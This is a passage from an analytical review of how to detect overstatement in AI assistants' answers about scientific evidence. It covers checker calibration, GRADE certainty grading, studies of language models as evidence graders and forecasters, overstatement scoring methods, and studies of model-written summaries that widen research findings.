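The guarantee fails when new material differs from the labelled set. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore-3B on questions about research papers, using other passages from the same paper as the unsupported evidence. These passages were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them, as intended. The same threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, which had an average score of 0.50. These were harder because their passages discussed the right topic but contradicted the claim. A target of 98% on the easy passages raised the share caught in SciFact to only 61%.

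The researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.83 to catch 90% of the SciFact cases. At that level, the checker would flag about 460 of every 1,000 citations in the research systems' answers. If 100 of those 1,000 citations were unsupported, at least 360 of the flags would be wrong.

The method can't prevent this, because it limits misses but not false flags. The threshold depends only on the scores of unsupported citations. Even a checker that assigned scores at random would meet a target of catching 90% of unsupported citations, by flagging about 90% of all citations. Using a better checker or accepting more misses reduces the number of false flags.

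Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating a checker on at least 200 flagged citations from the system it will monitor. But labelling only flagged citations leaves out unsupported ones that scored too high to be flagged, so the new threshold could be too low. A random sample avoids this but takes more work. If a tenth of the citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 2,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

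A calibration set for catching overstatement also needs to include overstated claims, such as a claim that magnesium improves sleep, cited to a source that says it "may improve" sleep. A threshold that catches nearly all unrelated passages and outright contradictions could still miss most overstated claims. To build a suitable set, people would have to agree on where partial support begins.

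## Grading how strong the evidence itself is

An answer can pass every citation check and still claim too much because its sources are weak. In *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, Lan, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 45 systematic reviews (studies that gather and assess the research on a question) of acupuncture for people who have trouble swallowing after a stroke. The conclusions of 44 reviews leaned towards a benefit. But the researchers also graded the certainty of the evidence behind 162 results in the reviews, and rated four as moderate, 92 as low and 66 as very low. They rated none as high, mainly because the trials had a high risk of bias. An assistant that cited all 44 reviews accurately would still not be justified in saying that acupuncture restores swallowing after a stroke.

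CiteTrace's suitability score wouldn't catch this, since it depends only on the type of source.

### How GRADE works

Lan and colleagues used GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which medical reviewers and guideline writers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers all the evidence on one outcome, so the same trials might give moderate certainty about sleep and very low certainty about side effects.

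The starting level depends on the type of study. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a seven-article guide to a simplified version of the system, randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. The grader then looks for five problems and takes off one or two levels for each serious one:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in the studies' methods could have distorted the results, for example if patients knew which treatment they were getting.
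- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree with each other, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the question.
- **Imprecision:** there is too little data to pin down the size of the effect.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* advises suspicion when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry.

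A grader can also raise the rating of well-run non-randomised studies if their pooled results suggest a large or very large effect, because bias alone is less likely to produce one. Older GRADE guidance also allows an upgrade if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

GRADE also ties each level to specific wording, which makes it especially useful for detecting overstatement. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard wording.

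| Certainty | GRADE's wording | Applied to magnesium |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk | Magnesium improves sleep |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk | Magnesium probably improves sleep |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk | Magnesium may improve sleep |
| Very low | The effects are very uncertain | The effect of magnesium on sleep is very uncertain |

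Under these rules, an unhedged statement indicates high certainty. Evidence often doesn't reach that level. Pacheco and colleagues collected 102 systematic reviews of medical cannabis and found no high-certainty evidence of benefit for any condition. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately, so high certainty that a treatment works doesn't determine whether anyone should take it.

### Grading the magnesium trial

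A grader has to start with a precise question, which Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) break into population, treatment, comparison and outcome. In the running example, the question might be whether magnesium improves sleep more than placebo does in people over 65 with insomnia.

The trial was randomised, so its evidence starts at high. If its methods were sound but a supplement company paid for it, a grader might take off one level for publication bias, since the company could have run other small trials without publishing them. The grader can't assess inconsistency between results with only one trial.

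Imprecision depends on what the claim asserts. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues ask graders to decide first whether they are rating the certainty that an effect exists or that it is large enough to matter. The second option requires a "minimal important difference", the smallest change that patients would care about. If the 95% confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, the grader lowers the rating.

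The magnesium trial's interval runs from 0.3 to 3.9 points. It excludes zero, so under this rule a claim that magnesium has some effect loses no levels for imprecision. But if the smallest improvement patients would care about is 1.5 points, the interval crosses that threshold, and a claim of a worthwhile benefit loses one level.

| What the claim asserts | Reasons to downgrade | Certainty | Suitable wording |
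|---|---|---|---|
| Some benefit for over-65s with insomnia | Publication bias | Moderate | Magnesium probably improves sleep at least slightly in this group |
| A worthwhile benefit for the same people | Publication bias, imprecision | Low | Magnesium may improve sleep noticeably in this group |
| A worthwhile benefit for adults of any age | Publication bias, imprecision, indirectness | Very low | It is very uncertain whether magnesium noticeably improves adults' sleep |

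A stricter grader might also mark down the first row, because a few unusual patients could shift the result in a trial of 48 people. None of the rows justifies the assistant's claim "Magnesium improves sleep". The claim "It is safe for everyone" gets no grade because there are no safety results.

Changing the threshold can even reverse the conclusion. If patients only cared about improvements of 3 points or more, the trial's estimate of 2.1 would fall short. Following Guyatt and colleagues, the grader would then rate the certainty that magnesium has little or no important effect. The interval crosses 3, so that claim would also have low certainty and should be worded as "Magnesium may make little difference to sleep". Someone has to choose the threshold for a program that grades evidence this way, because it can't be derived from the trial's data.

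### How often people agree on a grade

Two reviewers graded the acupuncture evidence independently, using the same written criteria. They gave the same grade to 111 of the 162 results, or 68.5%. Their weighted kappa, which counts close grades as partial agreement, was 0.456.

That is only moderate agreement, and the raw percentage makes it look stronger than it is. Almost all of the final grades were low or very low, so two people assigning grades at random in those proportions would match about 49% of the time. The agreement figure comes from one pair of reviewers and one set of poorly reported trials, and it may not hold elsewhere. Still, a program that matched one of these reviewers 70% of the time would do about as well as the other reviewer did.

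### Models as graders

Three studies tested whether language models can judge the strength of evidence, but gave the models very different amounts to read. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) showed models a medical claim with no source. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave them whole papers about a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gave them the studies included in published systematic reviews.

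| Study | What the model read | What it had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh | The claim alone | A four-level grade, mostly from an automated score | Median of 22% correct, against 25% for random guessing |
| Kokkas and colleagues | One full paper and a questionnaire | Ratings by three experts | Mostly within one level on a five-level scale |
| Polzak and colleagues | Abstracts or full texts of the review's studies | The review's conclusion | 62% correct for the best model |

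#### Grading from the claim alone

Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to rate the evidence behind each claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Six either gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the answer format. The other 16 did slightly worse than chance, and adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

The task may have been close to impossible, because someone who reads only "Magnesium improved sleep scores" can't tell whether the trial had 48 people or 4,800, or whether half of them dropped out. The labels also differ from proper GRADE ratings. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database that automatically scores trial reports for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh divided those scores into three bands and treated them as moderate, low and very low certainty. A doctor who saw only the claims would probably struggle to reproduce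 the bands too.

The study also looked for information about evidence strength inside the models. As a model reads a claim, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text. Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to predict the grade. The classifiers' median AUROC was 0.718, averaged over the four grades, so the activations contained some information about evidence strength.

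Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models' activations contain information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect. But a classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims did better than the classifiers trained on activations, with an AUROC of 0.789, and adding the activations to it made it worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifiers on two sources of grades and tested them on a third, their AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. The classifiers seem mostly to have learned which vocabulary goes with which grade in a particular collection.

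The classifiers' median accuracy was 47%. Random guessing would be expected to score 25%, but answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. A version that flagged claims with low or very low grades had a median accuracy of 70.6%, while flagging every claim would have scored 72.9%. The AUROC shows that the classifiers could rank claims better than chance, but a tool that flags weak evidence based on a claim's wording would make many mistakes.

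#### Grading a full paper

Kokkas and colleagues gave the models much more information. They chose 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the strength of each paper's evidence from 1 to 5. Most of the models' ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. The Gemini models were slightly lenient, and GPT-5 was slightly strict.

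Scoring within one level is easy on a five-level scale, since a rater who always answered 3 would be within one level of every 2, 3 and 4. On GRADE's scale, one level separates "probably" from "may".

The paper reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were indistinguishable from experts across the whole questionnaire. To test this, the researchers added a model's answers to those of the three experts and checked whether the average agreement between pairs of raters changed. Three of the six pairs in a group of four are still pairs of experts, so even a poor model could change only half of the scores being averaged. With only 24 papers, the test could also miss a real difference.

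In one mistake, the two Gemini models gave scores of 8 and 10 out of 10 to a paper that only reported a correlation between changes in mouse populations and rates of breast cancer. They were scoring it against the researchers' list of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and they credited it with meeting criteria such as showing that the exposure came before the cancer. An answer that relied on those scores would present a correlation as strong evidence of a cause.

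The models also missed most internal contradictions. A human evaluator had found 13 across the papers. Given the full texts, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found only one of them, and the other two models found none. When the researchers gave GPT-5 just the passages that contained the contradictions, it found 12, which suggests that it could recognise a contradiction but not reliably find one in a long paper. Reading papers in pieces might help, but choosing the right pieces is the hard part, and the researchers had already done that. The models found several contradictions that the human had missed, but also reported some that did not exist.

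#### Reaching a conclusion from several studies

Polzak and colleagues tested models on the next step, combining studies into a conclusion. They used 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews. Each question was about how an outcome under one treatment compared with the same outcome under another. The models could answer that it was higher, lower or the same, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was not enough data.

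The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the review's answer 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched it 60.4%. Accuracy was lower when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer that seemed plausible. An assistant that does this turns very low certainty into a confident claim. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence before answering did not remove the pattern.

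The researchers blame a lack of scientific scepticism for the errors, but missing information could explain some of them. Full texts were available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and the models received just the abstract for the rest. Abstracts often omit the flaws that lead a reviewer to call an effect uncertain.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. This gap is less striking than it looks, because the researchers had used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which studies agreed. If it had reached the right answer from each study separately, it would tend to reach the same answer from all of them together.

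None of the three studies tested a model released after 2025, so newer models may well do better. The results do show that a grader's accuracy depends on whether it has the methods sections as well as the findings.

### Weight of evidence

GRADE's four levels are easy to put into words, but they don't say how much a new result should change anyone's mind. Weight of evidence does. It compares how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

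weight of evidence = 10 × log10(chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor, and the weight is measured in decibans. A result that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false has a weight of 10 decibans. A negative weight means the result is evidence against the claim.

Updating a belief means converting it to odds and multiplying those odds by the Bayes factor. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that magnesium works starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and then reads about a small trial with a positive result. The invented figures below compare a well-run trial with one whose flaws make a positive result likely whether or not magnesium works.

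| | Well-run trial | Flawed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if magnesium works | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a positive result if it doesn't | 5% | 30% |
| Bayes factor | 12 | 2 |
| Weight of evidence | 10.8 decibans | 3.0 decibans |
| Odds after the trial | 3 | 0.5 |
| Belief after the trial | 75% | 33% |

Both trials could report the same improvement in the same words, and a citation checker would treat them alike. But the flawed trial should change the reader's belief much less, because its positive result is easy to explain even if magnesium doesn't work. GRADE lowers the rating of such evidence for risk of bias for the same reason.

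Weights from independent results add up. Two well-run trials like the one in the table would have a combined weight of 21.6 decibans and raise the belief from 20% to about 97%. A second report of the same trial would add no weight, since it contains no new evidence. Estimating the two probabilities is the hard part in practice, especially the chance of a positive result when the treatment doesn't work.

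### How models weigh single results

The weight of evidence can also be calculated from a change in belief. If a model's probability for a claim rises from 20% to 75% after it reads a result, it has given that result a weight of 10.8 decibans. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to build EDB-Bio, a benchmark of about 100,000 biological hypotheses. They cover how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

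Each hypothesis has a real experiment that tested it directly, but the model doesn't see that experiment. It gets up to 16 related results, some relevant and some not, and states the probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The hidden experiment provides the answer, so the grading doesn't rely on expert ratings.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were supported, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

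Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.288, both slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Yet they were fairly good at ranking the hypotheses, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Their main problem was giving probabilities that were too low. A model can rank every hypothesis correctly and still get a bad Brier score if it gives the true ones 20% and the false ones 5%.

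A model could have good reason to start with low probabilities, though. In the original drug and cancer-gene data, only about a tenth of measurements showed a significant effect or a gene that the cells needed, and the model might not know that the researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be supported. Telling the models to assume a 50% starting probability improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. Performance also varied by subject. On genetic variants, Opus 5 scored 0.202, clearly better than a constant guess.

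The size of a model's updates is a separate problem from where the model starts. When a model treats a result as worth 10 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times what they are when it treats a result as worth about zero. Igoe and colleagues summarised this relationship as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size on average and below 1 if the model overreacts.

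Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning first. When a result led it to raise its odds on a hypothesis tenfold, the true odds had risen only about 1.35 times. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, though less severely. The method somewhat exaggerates the problem, because each stated probability was a single random sample and some of the jumps were noise.

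The models overreacted to single results but learned little overall. After all 16 results, Opus 5 had moved towards the right answer by an average of only 1.39 decibans, which raises the odds by about 38%. A trained model moved 3.65 decibans on the same evidence. Presumably, many of Opus 5's jumps went the wrong way and cancelled others out. On the drug data, it also gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to measurements of the gene in question, although experts considered the gene measurements more relevant. An assistant that weighs evidence like this might present the latest small trial as a breakthrough and then reverse that conclusion after the next one.

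### What training on a proper scoring rule changed

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on the benchmark using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. The Brier score is one such rule. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, saying 70% gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25, so both exaggeration and excessive caution increase the expected penalty.

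The researchers made three versions of the trained model, Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, and the second reasons in text before stating one. Both learned from a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and learned from a different proper scoring rule. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between the stated probabilities and how often hypotheses given those probabilities turned out to be true.

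| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering immediately | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, answering immediately | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

Training made a relatively small model far better calibrated than the frontier models, and two of its three versions also ranked hypotheses better. When the researchers rescaled the frontier models' probabilities using known answers, without retraining the models, their calibration came close to Ibis0's, but their rankings stayed the same.

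Ibis0 also became better at judging single results. The version that answers immediately had a slope of 0.89, with a margin of error that included 1. However, this calculation leaves out updates of zero, and that version didn't change its probability after 68% of the results. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC but a slope of only 0.41. On genetic variants, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and seeing all 16 results raised this by only 5 points. A model can therefore forecast well mostly from what it already knows, so a good forecasting score is weak evidence that it can grade a study.

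The classifier's skill transferred only partly to new subjects. When the researchers trained it on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Even the scale may have transferred only because half of the hypotheses in every subject were true. Ordinary medical questions don't come with a fixed share of true hypotheses.

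EDB-Bio also gives each result as a short, structured summary that already includes the effect size and statistical significance. A program grading the evidence behind an assistant's answer would first have to find those details in a full paper and notice any flaws in the methods, which is where Kokkas and colleagues found models least reliable.

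## Scoring the gap between a claim and its evidence

After rating a claim's wording and grading its evidence, a program can compare the two by putting both on one scale and subtracting, or by dividing one by the other. Another approach is to train a model to predict the size of the gap without the separate ratings.

### Comparing levels on one scale

Putting both on one scale is the oldest approach, and it comes from research on science news. Sumner and colleagues had ranked the causal wording of press releases and journal articles by hand. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used those labels and the ones from the later replication to test programs that do the same job. They worked with four levels of causal wording:

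| Level | What the sentence asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | Magnesium has no link with sleep |
| 1 | Correlation | Magnesium is associated with better sleep |
| 2 | Conditional causation | Magnesium might improve sleep |
| 3 | Causation | Magnesium improves sleep |

Each test item pairs the main conclusion of a press release with that of the paper's abstract. The press release exaggerates if its conclusion has a higher level than the abstract's, and downplays if it has a lower one. Press releases exaggerated in 144 of the 663 pairs, downplayed in 113 and matched the abstract's level in 406, so understatement was almost as common as overstatement.

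Wright and Augenstein compared two programs. One read both sentences and predicted the label directly, while the other rated each sentence separately and then compared the levels. With similar training data, the direct program had an F1 of 47 out of 100, averaged over the three labels, and the level-comparing program had 57. More labelled sentences raised the level-comparing program's score to 61. Always answering "same" would score about 25.

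The test favours comparing levels, because the researchers derived the correct answers that way. Comparing levels can also still work when the ratings are wrong. If the true levels are 1 and 3, a program that rates them 0 and 2 still detects the exaggeration. Pairs where one sentence had "might cause" and the other had "causes" were among the hardest. The models were small by today's standards, but an assistant makes the same change when it drops a "may".

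A causal scale doesn't capture the main problem with the magnesium answer, which is that it generalises a finding about 48 older people with insomnia to everyone. Because the trial was randomised, its abstract could fairly use level 3 wording. "Magnesium improves sleep" is also level 3, so the gap is zero.

GRADE's four certainty levels work better here, because each level comes with matching wording. If very low certainty counts as 1 and high certainty as 4, the score is:

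gap = level of the wording − level of the evidence

A positive gap means the claim overstates the evidence, and a negative gap means it understates the evidence. The evidence levels below are the grades given earlier to the version of the trial that a supplement company paid for.

| Wording | What it asserts | Wording level | Evidence level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium improves sleep | A worthwhile benefit for adults of any age | 4 | 1 | +3 |
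| Magnesium may improve sleep | A worthwhile benefit for adults of any age | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Magnesium noticeably improves sleep in over-65s with insomnia | A worthwhile benefit for that group | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Magnesium probably improves sleep at least slightly in over-65s with insomnia | Some benefit for that group | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| It is very uncertain whether magnesium helps over-65s with insomnia at all | Some benefit for that group | 1 | 3 | −2 |

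The fourth row is an accurate rewrite. Adding "may" to the original sentence removes two of its three levels of overstatement, but one remains because the sentence still covers all adults. Narrowing a claim also closes the gap, because the same trial is stronger evidence for a narrower claim.

"It is safe for everyone" has no evidence level, because the trial has no safety results. A program could give the claim a separate label or treat the evidence as level 0, which makes the gap +4. "You should take it every night" doesn't fit on the scale.

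The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from "may" to "probably" might be larger or smaller than the step from "probably" to no hedge, so an average gap is hard to interpret. An average can also hide mistakes, because an answer with one claim at +2 and another at −2 would score zero. Reporting the shares of overstated and understated claims separately is safer.

A gap of one level is weak evidence of a problem, since either rating can be wrong. The two reviewers who graded the acupuncture evidence agreed on 68.5% of results. If the ratings of wording and evidence were each right 68.5% of the time, with independent errors, both would be right for about 47% of claims.

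### Predicting an overstatement score directly

James and colleagues' system, RIGOURATE, takes a claim and its evidence together and returns one score, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), instead of separate ratings.

They built it from 872 machine-learning papers submitted to two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, that have public peer reviews. To reduce noise from disagreements among reviewers, they kept only papers that had received the same overall score from every reviewer. Eight language models then labelled the papers in three steps:

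1. They picked out the sentences in each abstract and introduction that stated the authors' own findings, which produced 10,641 claims.
2. They chose the sentences, figures and tables in the body of the paper that supported each claim.
3. They scored each claim against that evidence, first using the paper alone and then again with each peer review.

For the claims used in testing, the reference score is the average of all these ratings.

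The peer reviews made little difference overall. They raised scores by an average of 0.028, and scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.79. Reviews tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, which the researchers interpret as better calibration. But if scores are noisy, extreme scores will usually move towards the middle when the same claims are scored again, even without reviews, so chance could explain some of this pattern.

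The agreement of 0.62 with human evaluators is based on 30 claims, less than 0.3% of the dataset. Two people with doctoral-level expertise rated the claims from 1 to 5, and the researchers sorted the automated scores into five matching bands. The paper gives no separate figure for how well the two evaluators agreed with each other.

James and colleagues then tested how closely other models could reproduce the reference scores. Their main measure was the concordance correlation coefficient:

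concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of references + (difference between their means)²)

Perfect agreement gives a concordance of 1. If three claims have reference scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the Pearson correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 0.3 too high. The means differ by 0.3, and both variances and the covariance are about 0.027, so concordance is about 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.09), or 0.37. Concordance also falls if the predictions are more or less spread out than the reference scores.

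| Model | Concordance | Pearson correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.347 | 0.360 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

Extra training let a small model outperform much larger ones, and access to the figures and tables improved its results further. Average error alone is a poor guide to how well a model scores claims. InternVL3.5-38B had a small average error but low concordance, which can happen when a model gives most claims a middling score.

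The 0.578 figure measures agreement with the average of eight models, not with people. One of the eight was a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the trained model, so the trained model may have picked up some of the larger model's tendencies while learning to judge evidence. If all eight models share a systematic error, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same error.

The test also gave each model the evidence the eight labellers had chosen. For a new paper, a program would have to find that evidence first. The best search model, after extra training, put 48% of the supporting passages in its top 20 results. Claims had about 27 supporting passages on average, so even a perfect search could not have fit them all into 20 results. But a sound claim will look overstated if the search misses the passage that contains the key result.

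James and colleagues didn't test RIGOURATE on any assistant's answers, so it is uncertain how well it would work on them. All the claims they used come from researchers describing their own machine-learning papers. An assistant's claim may combine several sources, and in medicine the evidence may depend on who enrolled in a trial and how many dropped out. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely.

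RIGOURATE also can't detect understatement, because its scale starts at "well stated". The claim "Nobody can say whether magnesium has any effect" would probably score 0, the same as an accurate summary of the trial.

### Changing only the wording

One way to test an overstatement scorer is to rewrite a claim at several strengths and keep the evidence the same. James and colleagues did this with the finding about how a model's numerical representations of sentences (embeddings) shift during training. Their trained model scored four versions:

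| Version of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| "Our observations suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several dynamics | 0.1 |
| "We find" that the embeddings move towards the origin, with more areas "better defined" | 0.2 |
| "Our analyses indicate a consistent inward movement" that "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that training makes the embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

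The scores are in a sensible order, but the demonstration covers only one finding and uses sentences the researchers wrote themselves. The third version also adds a point about under-represented regions that the experiments didn't directly measure, so some of its score reflects new content rather than a change in tone. The first two versions' scores differ by only 0.1, which is less than the model's average error of 0.153.

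A test like this can't show that a scorer uses the evidence, because a program that only looked for words such as "prove" and "consistent" could produce the same order. James and colleagues found that claims with higher overstatement scores did contain more words of this kind, such as "guaranteed" and "completely". The opposite test would keep the claim "Magnesium probably improves sleep" unchanged and replace the evidence, a survey of supplement users, with ten large trials. The overstatement score should fall as the evidence improves, while a score based only on wording should stay the same.

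Wording tests are still useful for exposing scorers that miss small changes. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) made sets of texts that differed in certainty, then ran older classifiers that score each text separately. The classifiers gave uniformly high scores, which made it hard to tell moderately certain texts from very certain ones. Subtracting one such score from another would therefore miss many real shifts in certainty.

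Belem and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.4-mini both texts and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. People find this comparison hard too. When 129 people judged a total of 240 pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.25. The model's rank correlation with the average human judgment was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. Its answer for a single pair is therefore unreliable, but its totals over hundreds of pairs are more useful.

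### Dividing confidence by evidence

DeVilling proposes a ratio instead of a difference:

ratio = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from the evidence

A ratio near 1 means that an answer's confidence matches its evidence. A ratio far above 1 indicates overstatement, and one far below 1 indicates understatement. Hedges and qualifiers would determine the numerator. For the denominator, DeVilling suggests measures such as how much the answer overlaps with text from authoritative sources. The paper presents the ratio as a guiding principle that isn't ready for use, and DeVilling did not test it.

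The ratio is unreliable when there is almost no support. The figures below are invented, and both quantities range from 0 to 1.

| Claim | Confidence | Support | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium improves sleep | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Magnesium might possibly help with hiccups | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.19 |
| The same hiccups claim, with slightly more support | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.18 |

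The ratio makes a guarded guess about hiccups look nearly seven times worse than a bold claim about sleep. An increase of 0.01 in the measured support, far smaller than any realistic measurement error, cuts the ratio in half. If the support is zero, the ratio is undefined. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids this, but then the choice of constant largely determines the scores of unsupported claims, which a detector most needs to handle well.

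Averages of ratios are misleading too. A claim with four times too much confidence has a ratio of 4, and one with four times too little has a ratio of 0.25. These errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios average about 2.1, which looks like overstatement. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios fixes this, though it doesn't help when a claim has no support.

The confidence and support scores also have no common unit. A ratio of 1 means "proportionate" only if 0.6 on the confidence scale represents the same strength as 0.6 on the support scale. There is no reason to expect this, because one score comes from counting hedges and the other from comparing text. Rescaling either score would change every ratio. Text overlap may also be a poor measure of support because, as DeVilling acknowledges, it depends on the quality of the texts being compared.

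Subtraction also requires a common unit. GRADE's standard wording provides a rough one. Probability is another option, because a program could compare the probability readers infer from a sentence with the probability the evidence justifies.

Even with probabilities, a ratio can make a serious overstatement look small. If the evidence justifies 90% confidence and an answer conveys 99%, the ratio is just 1.1, but the implied chance of being wrong has dropped from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The overstatement amounts to 10.4 decibans of evidence, almost as much as the positive result from the well-run magnesium trial added in the earlier example.

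### How summaries widen findings

The largest study of overstatement in model-written summaries uses a simpler comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Two experts marked whether each text contained a broad conclusion, which could be a generic, a present-tense claim about the results or a recommendation. A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not. A third person, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

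The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
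| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Six of the ten models had significantly higher odds of a broad conclusion than the original abstracts. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the medical abstracts contained.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, which is a little over twice as many, not five times. The experts were writing for other experts, so university press officers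 might have done worse.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. The effect could also come from longer summaries, since one broad sentence is enough to count against a summary and their analysis doesn't adjust for length.

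The study also counted summaries that narrowed a broad conclusion. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because 80 abstracts had conclusions that could be widened and only 20 had conclusions that could be narrowed. ChatGPT-4o widened 60% of the first group and narrowed 15% of the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet widened 18% and narrowed 15%, so it made the two kinds of error at similar rates.

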